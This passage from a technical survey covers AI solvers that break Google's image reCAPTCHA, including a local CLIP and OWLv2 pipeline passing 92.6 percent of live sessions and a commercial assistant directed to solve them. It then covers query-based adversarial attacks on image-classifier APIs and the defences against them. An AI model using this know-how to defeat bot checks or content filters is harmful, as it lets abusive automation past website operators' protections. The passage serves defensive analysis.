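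*An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google then moved from simple photographs to crowded street scenes, in which one bus might spread over several squares and a square with a crosswalk might also contain a car. Hossen and colleagues sent 100 live challenges to each vision service they tested. Labelling services from Google, Clarifai, Microsoft and Amazon solved 19, 27, 34 and 47 percent respectively, while services that return rectangles around objects solved 31 to 38 percent.

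Hossen and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf vision APIs were no longer effective, but their results support a weaker claim. A solver that passes 47 percent of challenges will pass at least one of three independent challenges about 85 percent of the time. The redesign cut the success rate of Google's service from 49 percent in the 2018 study to 19 percent, but it did less against a model trained for the task. The team's own detectors, trained in about 17 days on a server with one consumer graphics card, solved 83.25 percent of 788 live challenges.

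They also tested their solver on their own website under reCAPTCHA's three security settings. It passed 82 percent of 50 challenges on the easiest setting, 78 percent on the middle one and 84 percent on the strictest. These small samples show no sign that the strictest setting helped.

### Multimodal models, and models that run on a laptop

In 2025, Teoh and colleagues introduced Halligan, a solver built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that handled 26 kinds of test without training for any of them. Sivakorn and Gottlieb report a success rate of 60.7 percent at a cost of $0.024 per challenge. Salman and Bicakci (2026) report in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* that it solved 68 percent of reCAPTCHA challenges and typically took about 22 seconds.

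Multimodal models solve some types of image test far more often than others. In *COGNITION*, Wang and colleagues gave seven models 378 challenges of 18 types. With the instructions a person would see, the models solved 42.3 percent on average. More carefully written prompts raised this only to 43.4 percent. Eleven types had averages above 40 percent, including picking out an animal and following a path. Six stayed below 20 percent, including adding up dice, clicking icons in a given order, and placing a dot at the end of a car's route.

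GPT-5 sometimes explained the right method and still gave the wrong answer. In the route puzzle, it correctly described how to follow the coloured road, then clicked more than 700 pixels from the end of it. On one dice puzzle, it explained that it was counting only the top faces, and its sums were correct, but its total was 92 instead of 69, apparently because it had misread some of the dice. Worked examples in the prompt sometimes made things worse. In a test about finding an object in a grid, GPT-5 described the example picture instead of the one it had to solve.

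Zhang and Zhou found that multimodal models performed poorly on a wider collection of 61,464 CAPTCHAs from 31 vendors. Helping the models separate the instruction from the picture improved results by up to 69 percent, but many tests remained unsolved. The higher success rates on reCAPTCHA may therefore not apply to other CAPTCHAs. The poor results are less reassuring for a website that uses reCAPTCHA, since an attacker only has to solve the test on that site.

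Sivakorn and Gottlieb then replaced the API with two free models, neither of which needed training on CAPTCHAs. They used CLIP to compare each picture in the nine-picture test with the name of the object. They used OWLv2, which finds objects that a user names in words, for the sixteen-square test. The models ran on an ordinary laptop without a separate graphics processor and took less than a second per challenge. Together they passed 463 of 500 live sessions, or 92.6 percent.

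The team also gave written instructions to a commercial AI assistant running Claude Sonnet 5, as a person with no programming skills might do. It solved 191 of 200 saved nine-picture tests and 101 of 200 saved sixteen-square tests. But it was slow, taking 38 seconds per nine-picture test and 84 seconds per sixteen-square test. Live sessions expire after about two minutes, and so many timed out that the researchers didn't report a live success rate.

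### What a solved test costs

If every attempt costs the same and the attacker keeps going until one succeeds, then

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

If Halligan costs $0.024 per attempt and succeeds 60.7% of the time, each solution costs about 4 cents ($0.024 / 0.607). However, Salman and Bicakci describe the same price as $2.40 per 100 solutions. If that price already includes failed attempts, each solution costs 2.4 cents.

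Both figures exceed what attackers were already paying people to solve challenges. In 2016 the human service Decaptcher charged $2 per thousand solved reCAPTCHA challenges and refunded failures. It solved 321 of the 700 that Sivakorn and colleagues sent, taking 22.5 seconds on average. Wang and colleagues cite prices of 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge and accuracy of 80 to 90 percent for human services.

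| Solver | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per 1,000 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human service, 2016 | Failures refunded | 46% | $2 |
| Human services, range cited in *COGNITION* | 0.5 to 2 cents | 80–90% | $6 to $25 |
| Halligan, GPT-4o | 2.4 cents | 60.7% | $40 |
| AI assistant, nine pictures | 15.0 cents | 95.5% | $157 |
| AI assistant, sixteen squares | 26.8 cents | 50.5% | $531 |
| Local models, live sessions | Electricity only | 92.6% | About $0.17 |

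The assistant is expensive mainly because it works in many small steps and reprocesses its accumulated instructions at each one. A program that made a single API call per challenge would cost much less. *COGNITION* puts GPT-5's cost below 10 cents per success on the easier challenge types and ten to a hundred times higher on the hard ones.

The last row counts whole sessions, each of which may contain several challenges. It assumes a 30-watt laptop and electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out the cost of the laptop and internet connection, and the work of writing the software. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's solver took about 104 seconds per pass, including the time lost on failed sessions. At that rate, one laptop running one session at a time gets about 830 passes a day, so time limits this attacker far more than money does.

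### Retries

The other calculation that matters is the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If attempts are independent, a solver with Halligan's 60.7 percent success rate has a 94 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. At 40 percent, the threshold Wang and colleagues use to separate broken tests from resistant ones, the chance is 78 percent.

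The independence assumption can fail badly when an average covers several kinds of test. Suppose a solver passes 90 percent of one kind and 10 percent of another, for an average of 50 percent. The formula gives an 87.5 percent chance of success within three attempts. But if each website uses only one of the two kinds, the chance is 99.9 percent on one site and 27 percent on the other, which averages 63.5 percent. An operator should use the rate for the test on its own site.

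Attempts can also depend on one another because the solver remembers what went wrong. Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 keep its earlier reasoning and told it whether each answer had passed. Across nine difficult test types, the model with memory succeeded within three attempts 24.4 percent of the time, compared with the 21.0 percent predicted by the formula. This is consistent with memory helping little, but there were only five rounds per type. One type rose from a predicted 0 percent to 40 percent (two successes out of five), and another fell from 66 percent to 40 percent.

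Limiting the number of attempts per session reduces the share of sessions that a solver passes, but it doesn't change the solving cost per success if the attacker can open another session. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the limit is *k*, the average number of attempts per session is [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / *p*. Dividing this by the probability that the session succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives 1/*p* attempts per success, whatever the limit. The limit therefore adds to the attacker's cost only if a new session costs money, for example because it requires a new account. A limit of two also locks out people who need a third attempt, which was most people on China Railway's site.

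### Why the local solver passed 92.6 percent of sessions

Models that solved about half of individual challenges passed more than nine in ten sessions, mainly because reCAPTCHA kept offering new challenges after a failure and the researchers allowed up to 20 challenges per session.

Retries can't be the whole explanation, though, because with them included, the formula predicts more success than the sessions showed. Two-thirds of the live challenges had sixteen squares, so the expected solve rate was about 48 percent. If one right answer were enough, the chance of failing 20 challenges in a row would be around two in a million, and successful sessions would take about two challenges on average. But 37 of the 500 sessions failed, and the successful ones took 4.8 challenges on average. Google's system probably requires several right answers from some visitors, or keeps testing visitors it flags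 as suspicious regardless of their answers.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb give a second reason, that live marking is looser than their own. They counted a saved challenge as solved only if every square was right, but they say reCAPTCHA might accept a square that shows the motorcycle's rider. The effect could be large, though they didn't measure it. With the per-square accuracies of 94 and 95 percent worked out earlier, allowing one wrong square would raise the solve rates from 58 to about 91 percent and from 43.5 to about 81 percent. However, Google removed this kind of tolerance after 2016, and Hossen and colleagues found almost none in tests that replace each picture after a click. Someone could settle the matter by submitting answers with one deliberate mistake and counting how many pass, as the 2016 team did.

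The failures are also hard to interpret. Sessions with only nine-picture tests passed 99.5 percent of the time, while those in which at least half the tests were sixteen-square passed 86 percent. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call the sixteen-square test the main cause of failure, but they also attribute failures to Google's continuing suspicion rather than to wrong answers. Both could be true if Google shows the harder test to the visitors it trusts least. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because the mix of tests in a session depends partly on how the session is going.

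For a website, the session rate is more useful for planning than the single-challenge rate. If a vendor advertises a test as "57 percent resistant" based on single challenges, the test may stop only one bot in fourteen over a full session.

### Asking for exact positions and counts

Wang and colleagues used the models' weaknesses to redesign an easy test. In the original, the solver had to pick the square that contained a certain animal, and the strongest models succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. In the new version, the solver has to click within 15 pixels of every visible eye of the animal. Some animals face the camera and others stand in profile, so the solver also has to notice whether one or two eyes are visible.

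The solve rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 0 percent. These models often clicked on the face but too far from the eye, or clicked where a second eye would have been if the animal had faced forwards. The abstract's claim of a drop from over 95 percent to 0 is true of the GPT models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3 percent and Qwen3-VL 20 percent.

Those last two numbers look worse if an attacker can retry. At 23.3 percent, three independent attempts give a 55 percent chance of success, and five give 73 percent. The zeros also call for some caution because the test may have been small. A rate of 23.3 percent would be consistent with 7 successes in 30 challenges. If the test used 30 challenges, a model with a true success rate of 10 percent would still score zero about one time in 24.

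The redesign also makes the test harder for some people. Wang and colleagues argue that pointing to eyes is natural for humans, but they report no test with human users. Hitting a target within 15 pixels is easy with a mouse and a steady hand, but it will be harder on a small phone screen, or for someone with a tremor or poor eyesight. People who can't see the picture need another kind of test, usually audio, and an attacker can choose that one too. Hossen and colleagues note that researchers broke reCAPTCHA's audio test in 2017. A website that hardens only its picture test may therefore gain very little security.

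Before adopting a new test, an operator could give it to a few hundred people, including some who use assistive technology, and to the best available models. If people pass 90 percent of the time and the best model passes 20 percent of the time, allowing three attempts raises those rates to 99.9 and 49 percent. The extra attempts let in nearly everyone who failed the first time, but they raise the model's pass rate more. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on what a bot can do once it gets in.

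Detectors trained specifically for an eye-clicking test are a worse threat to it than the general models in *COGNITION*. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues studied tests that asked people to click distorted characters in the right order, which also requires exact positions. Commercial text-reading services solved between 2 and 51 percent of the challenges. The team's own models solved 46, 74 and 69 percent on the three versions of the test. For two of those versions, the team had trained detectors on 2,000 labelled challenges each, which took 7 and 12 hours. Eyes are probably no harder to find than distorted Chinese characters, so a popular eye-clicking test might resist general models for a while but fall quickly to a detector trained for it.

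General models are improving too. Every model tested on the eye test dates from 2025, so we can't assume the result holds for their successors. Wang and colleagues recommend changing the pictures and wording regularly and watching for a sudden rise in pass rates. Operators would get an earlier warning by testing each major new model on the same private set of challenges when it comes out.

### Noise, adversarial images and illusions

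Website operators can also use adversarial examples to protect their sites. They can't see which model the solver uses, so they are in the same position as someone preparing a transfer attack.

Sivakorn and colleagues tried a crude version in 2016 by drawing a grid of lines over each picture. The attack's success rate fell to 16 percent with Clarifai and 13 percent with a free local library. The services still recognized pictures of animals because they classified the grid as a cage. The team called the grid a temporary measure because software can remove such noise.

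By 2020 reCAPTCHA was showing some very noisy pictures. Hossen and colleagues cut 52 of them into squares and sent the 172 squares that contained target objects to four labelling services. Amazon's returned the exact name of the object for 70 squares, and the other three did so for between 19 and 31. Google's own service labelled part of a fire hydrant as "leaf", "grass" and "plant". The team suspected that some of the noise was adversarial but couldn't prove it. Their own detectors found less than 60 percent of the objects at first, and 73 percent after retraining on artificially blurred and noisy images. Adding 500 noisy reCAPTCHA pictures to the training data improved the detectors further.

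Salman and Bicakci simulated this contest with a continually learning solver that combines a small, fast classifier with a free multimodal model, which takes over when the classifier has low confidence. Changes of up to 4 brightness steps, designed against the classifier, cut its accuracy on single pictures from 83 percent to 0. The multimodal model still got 75 percent right because the changes weren't designed against it. The solver then used the multimodal model's answers as labels to retrain the classifier, raising its accuracy to 65 percent without human help. Correct labels would have raised it to 71 percent. In a simulated year in which the website redesigned its changes every month, the solver recovered every time.

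The simulation covers one classifier and one helper model. A website might do better by designing its changes against several models at once, as attackers do when they prepare images for commercial targets. But the website has to keep every picture readable for people, and a solver's owner can test new pictures in private and retrain overnight.

Using new kinds of object doesn't delay attackers for long either. The classifier had never learned to recognise taxis, but after ten training pictures, about as many as two challenges supply, it found 96 percent of them. Boats were harder because they vary so much in appearance, and with only six training pictures it found 48 percent.

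Visual illusions exploit the gap between what a person and a model notice in a picture. Wang and colleagues mention IllusionCAPTCHA, a design by Ding and colleagues on which leading models performed close to random guessing. The protection this gives depends on the number of options. With four choices, random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time on one attempt and 58 percent of the time within three, so the website would need more options or several rounds.

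All these methods make the image harder for some people to interpret. Heavy noise is a particular problem for people with low vision, and not everyone sees the same illusion. Distorted text was also hard for people to read. Zhang and Zhou cite a 2014 result in which software read it with over 99 percent accuracy and people with 33 percent.

### Reputation checks

Since image tests no longer separate people from programs very well, Google has moved towards skipping them, and most visitors never see one. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA scores a visitor's behaviour from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (probably human), and the website chooses the lowest score it will accept.

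Better image recognition doesn't directly weaken a defence based on reputation, so it may last longer than a new puzzle. Its strength depends on how hard a good reputation is to fake. This wasn't hard in 2016, when Sivakorn and colleagues found that Google trusted browsers with almost no history, and they collected 52,000 to 60,000 passes a day from a single IP address. Google changed the system afterwards. The researchers recommended basing trust on something that attackers can't create in bulk, such as a verified phone number.

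That kind of trust requires users to give up some privacy, because the service has to collect information about their browser, their cookies and sometimes their activity on other sites. People who clear their cookies or browse in private mode give it less information and look more like bots. Requiring an account would shut them out, as the 2016 team admitted. New users have the same problem. In the team's tests, even a phone-verified Google account had to be 60 days old before it could skip the pictures.

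The most important decision is how to treat visitors with a low score. Many websites show them an image test, a fallback that Sivakorn and Gottlieb call the weakest link. Suppose the score alone would let in 5 percent of bots and 90 percent of people. If the remaining bots get an image test that they pass 92.6 percent of the time, 93 percent of all bots get in, so the reputation check adds almost no protection. If the website instead refuses everyone with a low score, it lets in only 5 percent of bots but turns away one person in ten.

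Between those two extremes, a website could let doubtful visitors in but limit what they can do, for example by holding their first posts for review or allowing one new account a day. This protects what the attacker wants without asking anyone to prove they are human, though honest newcomers face some delay.

### What API owners can and can't prevent

Companies that sell vision APIs can give these tests only limited protection by refusing CAPTCHA images, because some solvers don't use a commercial API. As early as 2016, the version of Sivakorn and colleagues' system that used no online service solved 41.57 percent of challenges, close to what Decaptcher's human workers managed. By 2026 the free models needed no labelled pictures and no training.

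If a commercial model refuses to solve these tests, the attacker may have to use a less accurate one. On saved nine-picture challenges, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 95.5 percent and CLIP 58 percent, so an attacker who lost access to the commercial model would need more attempts. On sixteen-square tests, the difference was much smaller, at 50.5 percent against 43.5 percent. On the live site, the local models passed nearly every session, faster than the commercial model and at almost no cost.

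Refusals by API owners probably help most with new tests that only the strongest models can solve. Even then the protection is incomplete, because Qwen3-VL, which solved a fifth of the eye-clicking challenges, is an open model that anyone with enough hardware can run without an API owner seeing the queries. With 235 billion parameters, it won't fit on an ordinary laptop, which keeps out some attackers for now. The website still has to choose its test and its limits on new accounts as if no API owner could refuse an attacker's queries.

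## Limiting what each answer reveals and hardening the classifier

An API owner can do little about people who use the service to solve CAPTCHAs, but has more control over attacks on its own classifier. The simplest defences handle each image without keeping a record of earlier ones. The owner can put less information in the answer, alter the image before classifying it, or train a classifier that is harder to fool.

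### Returning less

Rounding the scores hides small changes from an attacker. The two-pixel classifier from earlier gives the image (0.5, 0.5) a "cat" score of 0.731. To estimate the slope for pixel *a*, an attacker raises it by one brightness step (1/255) and gets 0.7349, then lowers it by one step from its original value and gets 0.7272. Dividing the difference, 0.0077, by 2/255 gives the correct slope of 0.98. If the service rounds to two decimals, both scores are 0.73, so the estimated slope is zero.

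The attacker can get around the rounding with a bigger step. Changing the pixel by 0.1 each way gives 0.8176 and 0.6225, which round to 0.82 and 0.62, so the estimated slope is now 1.00. The NES attack uses only the slope's sign, so this estimate is as good as the exact value. A real classifier's score doesn't change in a straight line, so bigger steps make the estimate less accurate, and rounding still slows the search somewhat.

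Rounding or withholding scores does not affect a decision-based attack. Along the direction that darkens *a* and brightens *b*, the label changes at a distance of 1/7, or about 0.143. At 0.14 the service still returns "cat", and at 0.15 it doesn't. Binary search needs only the label, so it finds the boundary in the same eight queries whether the service reports scores to eight decimals, to two decimals or not at all.

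Removing the scores altogether used to be a decent defence. In the 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the median attack needed about 230 times as many queries with labels alone as with every score visible. Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues ran Square Attack, which uses scores, on an undefended ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 99.5 percent of images, with an average of 134 queries per success. Under the same limits, Liu and colleagues' label-only DPAttack succeeded on 97.5 percent, with an average of 131. The two teams used different images, so the small differences mean little, but hiding the scores of a classifier like this no longer protects it much.

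Returning only labels makes an API less useful to customers. A forum, for example, can't choose its own threshold or send borderline images to a moderator. Broad ratings, like Google's five levels for adult content, are a reasonable compromise, though they reveal more than a yes or no. An attacker who sees a rating drop from "very likely" to "likely" knows that the search is making progress.

Returning fewer labels inconveniences customers less. It would also have made the skiing attack on Google harder, since the attacker needed "dog" to stay among the returned labels. Li and colleagues point out that a full set of probabilities leaks more information than a single confidence score, because the probabilities depend on one another. A company that sells a filter for prohibited images could therefore return only the single score.

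Rounding does little to stop an attacker from copying a simple model. The three answers used to copy the toy classifier round to 0.38, 0.99 and 0.08. An attacker who solves the equations with those numbers gets weights of 5.08 and −1.95 instead of 5 and −2.

### Scores that mislead a search

An owner whose customers need scores can make those scores less useful to an attacker. Adding random noise, the obvious method, performs badly. In Javeri and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, Square Attack still succeeded on 83.5 percent of images. The noise also changed some top labels, which lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

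*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random number before turning them into probabilities. This keeps the labels in the same order, so the top label never changes. With multipliers between 0.5 and 10, the range Javeri and colleagues used to test this defence, Square Attack's success rate fell to 59.8 percent.

Customers who use the scores would notice the random scaling, though. The toy classifier's raw score for (0.5, 0.5) is 1, which gives a true "cat" score of 0.731, but the reported score could be anything from 0.62 to 1.00. A forum that blocks images scoring above 0.8 should let this one through, but it would block it about nine times out of ten.

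An owner can also reverse the direction in which scores appear to change, instead of randomising them. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the margin, the gap between the two highest raw scores. An attack succeeds when the margin reaches zero. The defence divides the possible margins into intervals, each 6 units wide, and reverses the direction within each one, so true margins of 5, 4 and 3 are reported as 1, 2 and 3. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. The reported margin stays positive, so the label doesn't change.

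Chen and colleagues also adjust the reported confidence to match how often the classifier is right. On an ImageNet classifier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 5.4 to 4.3 percentage points. Such an improvement is unusual for a defence, although the score for an individual image can still be far from accurate.

The weakness is that an attacker can reverse the search too. Chen and colleagues anticipated this and designed a second version, in which the reported margin rises and falls in a wave. This version resisted attack in their tests, which allowed 100 queries on small images. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) then tried a search that changes direction whenever it stops making progress. They gave it 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a WideResNet-50 classified correctly before the attack, with a limit of 0.05. The table shows the percentage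 of photographs the classifier still classified correctly. The last column gives the lowest result across four versions of Square Attack.

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary attack | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random noise on the input | 95.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Reversed scores | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 |
| Wave-shaped scores | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100 | 72.3 | 60.9 |

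Reversing the scores appears to be the best defence against the ordinary attack but the worst once the attacker adapts. Dashtbani and colleagues describe a similar adaptation, called Pendulum, and report that it raised attack success against the wave-shaped version of the defence by more than 35 percent.

Fu and colleagues also proposed the Dashed Line Defense in the last row. Within each interval, the reported margin jumps back and forth between a rising line and a falling one, so neither direction is reliable for long. The most effective attack against it accepted some apparently worse images early on and fewer later. The defence can shift the margin by up to 6 units, which is enough to change the reported confidence substantially. With only two classes, a true margin of 5 means 99.3 percent confidence, while a reported margin of 1 means 73.1 percent.

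Javeri and colleagues' own defence uses the classifier's gradient to find the change to the scores that will point the attacker furthest in the wrong direction. On a vision transformer (a newer type of image classifier), it cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.9 to 33.8 percent. They also tried two adaptive attacks, one that averages repeated answers and one that reverses direction, and report a worst case of 30.1 percent. The ordinary attack's 33.8 percent is the fairer figure because it is higher, apparently under the same limit. It is still lower than the worst cases for wave-shaped scores (40.5 percent) and random scaling (36.2 percent).

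However, both adaptive attacks targeted other defences. Averaging removes randomness, which this defence doesn't use. An attack built against this defence might do considerably better.

This defence takes about 15 percent more computing time and changes the scores more, on average, than any other defence in the comparison. The changes to all the probabilities for an image add up to 0.58 on average, about twice the total for the wave-shaped scores. With two labels, that is like reporting 0.61 and 0.39 when the true scores are 0.90 and 0.10.

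A bigger problem for all the defences that preserve the top label is that a label-only attack can ignore the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022 but considered such attacks too inefficient to matter because they took thousands of queries. DPAttack's successful attacks on ResNet-50 took a median of 36 queries. Misleading scores may still stop someone who runs a standard score-based attack without thinking about it, but against anyone else they mostly make the product worse.

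### Noise and filters on the input

If the service adds random noise to each image before classifying it, two identical queries can get different scores. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the defense's effect depends on the size of the service's noise relative to the attacker's steps. The attacker's search compares the scores of two similar images, and this comparison becomes unreliable when the noise changes the scores more than the attacker's own change does.

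In the toy example, random noise of about 0.05 per pixel makes the score vary by about 0.05. The difference between two answers then varies by about 0.07, which swamps the 0.0077 that the attacker wants to measure. The attacker can send each image *n* times and average the answers, and the error of the average falls with the square root of *n*:

error ≈ 0.07 / √*n*

Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many queries. To bring it down to half the true difference of 0.0077, the attacker needs about 340 repeats of each image, or 680 queries to measure one slope. With the larger step of 0.1, the true difference is 0.195, so one query per image is usually enough.

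An owner can make exact repeats of a query useless by always adding the same noise to the same image, but an attacker only has to change one unimportant pixel slightly each time to get fresh noise.

Qin and colleagues tested averaging on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 0.05, a total of 10,000 queries, and noise of strength 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Queries averaged per answer | Square Attack success | Average queries | NES success | Average queries |
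|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7% | 93 | 23.8% | 2,533 |
| 5 | 80.0% | 145 | 22.5% | 5,240 |
| 10 | 82.9% | 328 | 21.9% | 5,658 |

Averaging ten answers halved the number of failures for Square Attack, and most of that reduction came from the first five answers. Qin and colleagues' conclusion that averaging has a limited effect is true for NES, which runs out of queries before it can take enough steps.

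Choosing a better step size helps the attacker even more. When the team tuned both the step size and the number of repeats on ResNet-50, Square Attack got past the noise on about 90 percent of images, with an average of 82 queries. The noise had seemed much more effective in Fu and colleagues' test, where the classifier still classified 53 percent of the images correctly. Their four attacks varied the search direction and the rule for accepting a change, but testers also need to vary the step size before trusting such a result.

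Unlike altered scores, input noise can affect a decision-based attack, because an image close to the boundary gets different labels on different queries. In the toy example, with noise of 0.02, an image at a distance of 0.14 gets the wrong label about 43 percent of the time, although the noiseless classifier would still call it a cat. But the attacker can move the image to 0.18, where it gets the wrong label 99 percent of the time. That change is about a quarter larger than the attacker would need without noise, so the noise is a fairly small obstacle.

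The noise reduced ResNet-50's accuracy for honest customers from 74.9 to 73.0 percent. It also makes the service inconsistent. A forum that blocks a picture on Monday and accepts the same file on Tuesday will have trouble explaining the decision to the user.

Resizing, compression and most filters aren't random, so an attacker searching through the service can adapt to them. They are more useful against an image prepared elsewhere, although JPEG compression helped much less than a median filter in Jia and colleagues' transfer tests.

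Filters can also remove the visible noise that worked well against cloud services in 2019. Goodman and Wei recommend a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, for grainy noise, and a median filter for isolated black and white dots. If only one of an image's three colour channels contains data, they propose converting the image to greyscale or treating it as an attack. They couldn't retrain the commercial services, so they tested their defences on their own classifier for four kinds of animals. They report that the defences worked against noise, rotation and colour removal, but they knew of no effective protection against blending two photographs.

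Each filter suits one kind of noise, so the operator has to guess which kind an attacker will use. Filters may also blur details that customers need, such as small print on a scanned receipt.

Purification replaces the simple filter with a model that tries to redraw the image as it was before the attack. It can remove more complicated changes, but it needs extra computing for every image and might invent or erase details. Attackers can also adapt their search to a purifier. Fu and colleagues note that denoising steps built into a classifier can help against standard attacks but often fail against adaptive ones. Another approach readjusts the classifier for every incoming image. Chen and colleagues put the extra computing for one such method at more than 700 percent, which would be hard to justify for a service that charges a tenth of a cent per image.

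### Adversarial training

The defences so far leave the classifier's mistakes in place and try to make them harder to find. Adversarial training tries to remove the mistakes by training the classifier on images altered to fool it. As a formula, the owner looks for the weights *w* that solve

min over *w* of the average, over all training images, of [ max over ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε of loss(*w*, *x* + *d*, *y*) ].

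Here *y* is the correct label, and the loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner part is an attack. For each training image, it searches for the change *d* within the limit ε that increases the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those altered images. The owner can use the gradient for both parts, so they don't need a black-box search. Training takes several times as much computation because the inner attack has to run repeatedly as the weights change.

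The toy classifier shows why adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy. Its formula is 5*a* − 2*b* − 0.5, so the worst change of size ε lowers the result by (5 + 2)ε. For the image (0.5, 0.5), the formula gives 1, so the attacker needs an ε of 1/7. Suppose adversarial training replaces the formula with 5*a* − 1.5, which ignores the second pixel. The image still scores 1, but the attacker now needs an ε of 1/5. The classifier is harder to fool because it no longer uses the second pixel, which was a weak clue. But if (0.25, 0.1) really is a cat, the new formula misclassifies an image that the old one got right.

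Real classifiers lose substantial accuracy. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 4 brightness steps.

| Classifier | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy after Square Attack, 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 77.1% | 9.3% |
| WideResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.3% | 51.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Ordinary | 78.2% | 11.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Adversarial | 63.9% | 51.5% |

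For a service that handles a million images a day, the drop on WideResNet-50 would mean about 108,000 extra mistakes daily, nearly all of them on images from honest customers. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and a newer or larger one may lose less, so an owner should measure the loss on its own images. An attacker with the gradient would probably fool more images than Square Attack did, so the last column is not a worst case.

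The benefit shrinks when the attacker can make larger changes. Qin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50, allowing the attacker changes of up to about 13 brightness steps and up to 10,000 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 84 percent of images. Adding random noise to the input reduced that to 61 percent, the best result in their ImageNet comparison. But accuracy without an attack was 58.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent for the ordinary classifier.

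Adversarial training makes label-only attacks harder too. Liu and colleagues tested several of them on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 queries per image. RayS succeeded on 44.5 percent of images, ADBA on 45 percent, and the two versions of DPAttack on 48.5 and 50.5 percent. With the same query limit, the attacks succeeded on almost all images against an undefended ResNet-50. When DPAttack succeeded, it needed a median of 73 to 90 queries on the trained classifier, compared with 36 to 44 on the ResNet-50. The two classifiers are different networks, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

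DPAttack beats the older RayS by only four to six points here, so a hardened classifier also seems to reduce the benefit of recent improvements in these attacks. But a success rate of about 50 percent is enough for an attacker who needs only one of several prohibited pictures to get through.

Training against small pixel changes doesn't prepare a classifier for rotation, cropping or missing colours. Goodman and Wei suggest adding randomly rotated, resized, cropped and greyscale pictures to the training data. This takes much less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't require generating adversarial examples during training, and it matches the simple edits that real attackers seem to prefer. A filter operator should probably try this augmentation first.

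### Choosing among them

The choice of defense depends first on what the service already reveals. A forum where users see only whether a post appears has no scores to hide, so it has to change how it processes inputs or harden the classifier. If the forum buys its filter from a vendor that sells scores to anyone, attackers can buy them too, so what the vendor reveals also matters.

A company that sells labels could begin by rounding scores to the precision its customers use. Adversarial training is harder to justify for such a company, because its customers pay for accuracy and an altered label rarely hurts anyone. It may be worth the extra mistakes it causes in a filter, especially if people review the images the filter blocks.

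| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Benefit | Loss to honest customers | Strongest counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores, fewer labels | Score-based search; copying, slightly | Hides small score changes | Small, if they don't need the detail | Larger steps recover the slope |
| Labels only | Score-based search; copying | Attacker must use a label-only search | No thresholds or borderline cases | DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries |
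| Noisy or randomly scaled scores | Score-based search | Random scaling cut Square Attack from 99.5% to 59.8% | The same image gets different scores | Averaging helps the attacker; label-only attacks ignore scores |
| Misleading scores | Score-based search | Best version kept 61% of images correct in the worst of four attacks | Individual scores can be far off | Label-only attacks ignore scores |
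| Random noise on the input | Score-based and label-only search | Attacker needs more queries or larger changes | About 2 points of accuracy; inconsistent answers | Tuned Square Attack succeeded on about 90% of images |
| Filters, compression, purification | Transfer attacks; visible noise | A median filter cut one transfer attack from 85.5% to 60.5% | Lost detail; extra computing for purification | A search through the service adapts; blended photographs still work |
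| Adversarial training | Score-based and label-only search | Accuracy under Square Attack rose from 9% to 51% | 11 to 14 points of accuracy in 2022 tests | DPAttack succeeded on about half of images within 1,000 queries |

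## Detecting attacks from the history of queries

Rounding, noise and adversarial training handle each image independently of earlier queries. In stateful detection, the service keeps a record of those queries, compares each new image with earlier ones, and acts if it finds a suspicious resemblance, which may indicate that an attacker is searching for an adversarial image.

Attacks such as HopSkipJump and Square Attack send similar queries because they repeatedly change an image slightly and check the model's answer. The limit on how far the final image may differ from the original makes this similarity hard to avoid. If two images are both within 0.05 of the same original in every pixel value, they differ from each other by at most 0.1 in any value, and photographs of different scenes are hardly ever that close. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive queries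 in three attacks on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together, by the L2 norm, than random pairs of photographs.

Such a detector raises an alarm when an image resembles an earlier one, whatever its class. This differs from flagging a query, which the classifier does by assigning the image to the prohibited class.

### The parts of a detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) divides these detectors into a few parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a shorter description, and a similarity measure compares this description with those of earlier queries, which are kept in a query store. If the similarity passes a threshold, the service takes some action, such as rejecting the query.

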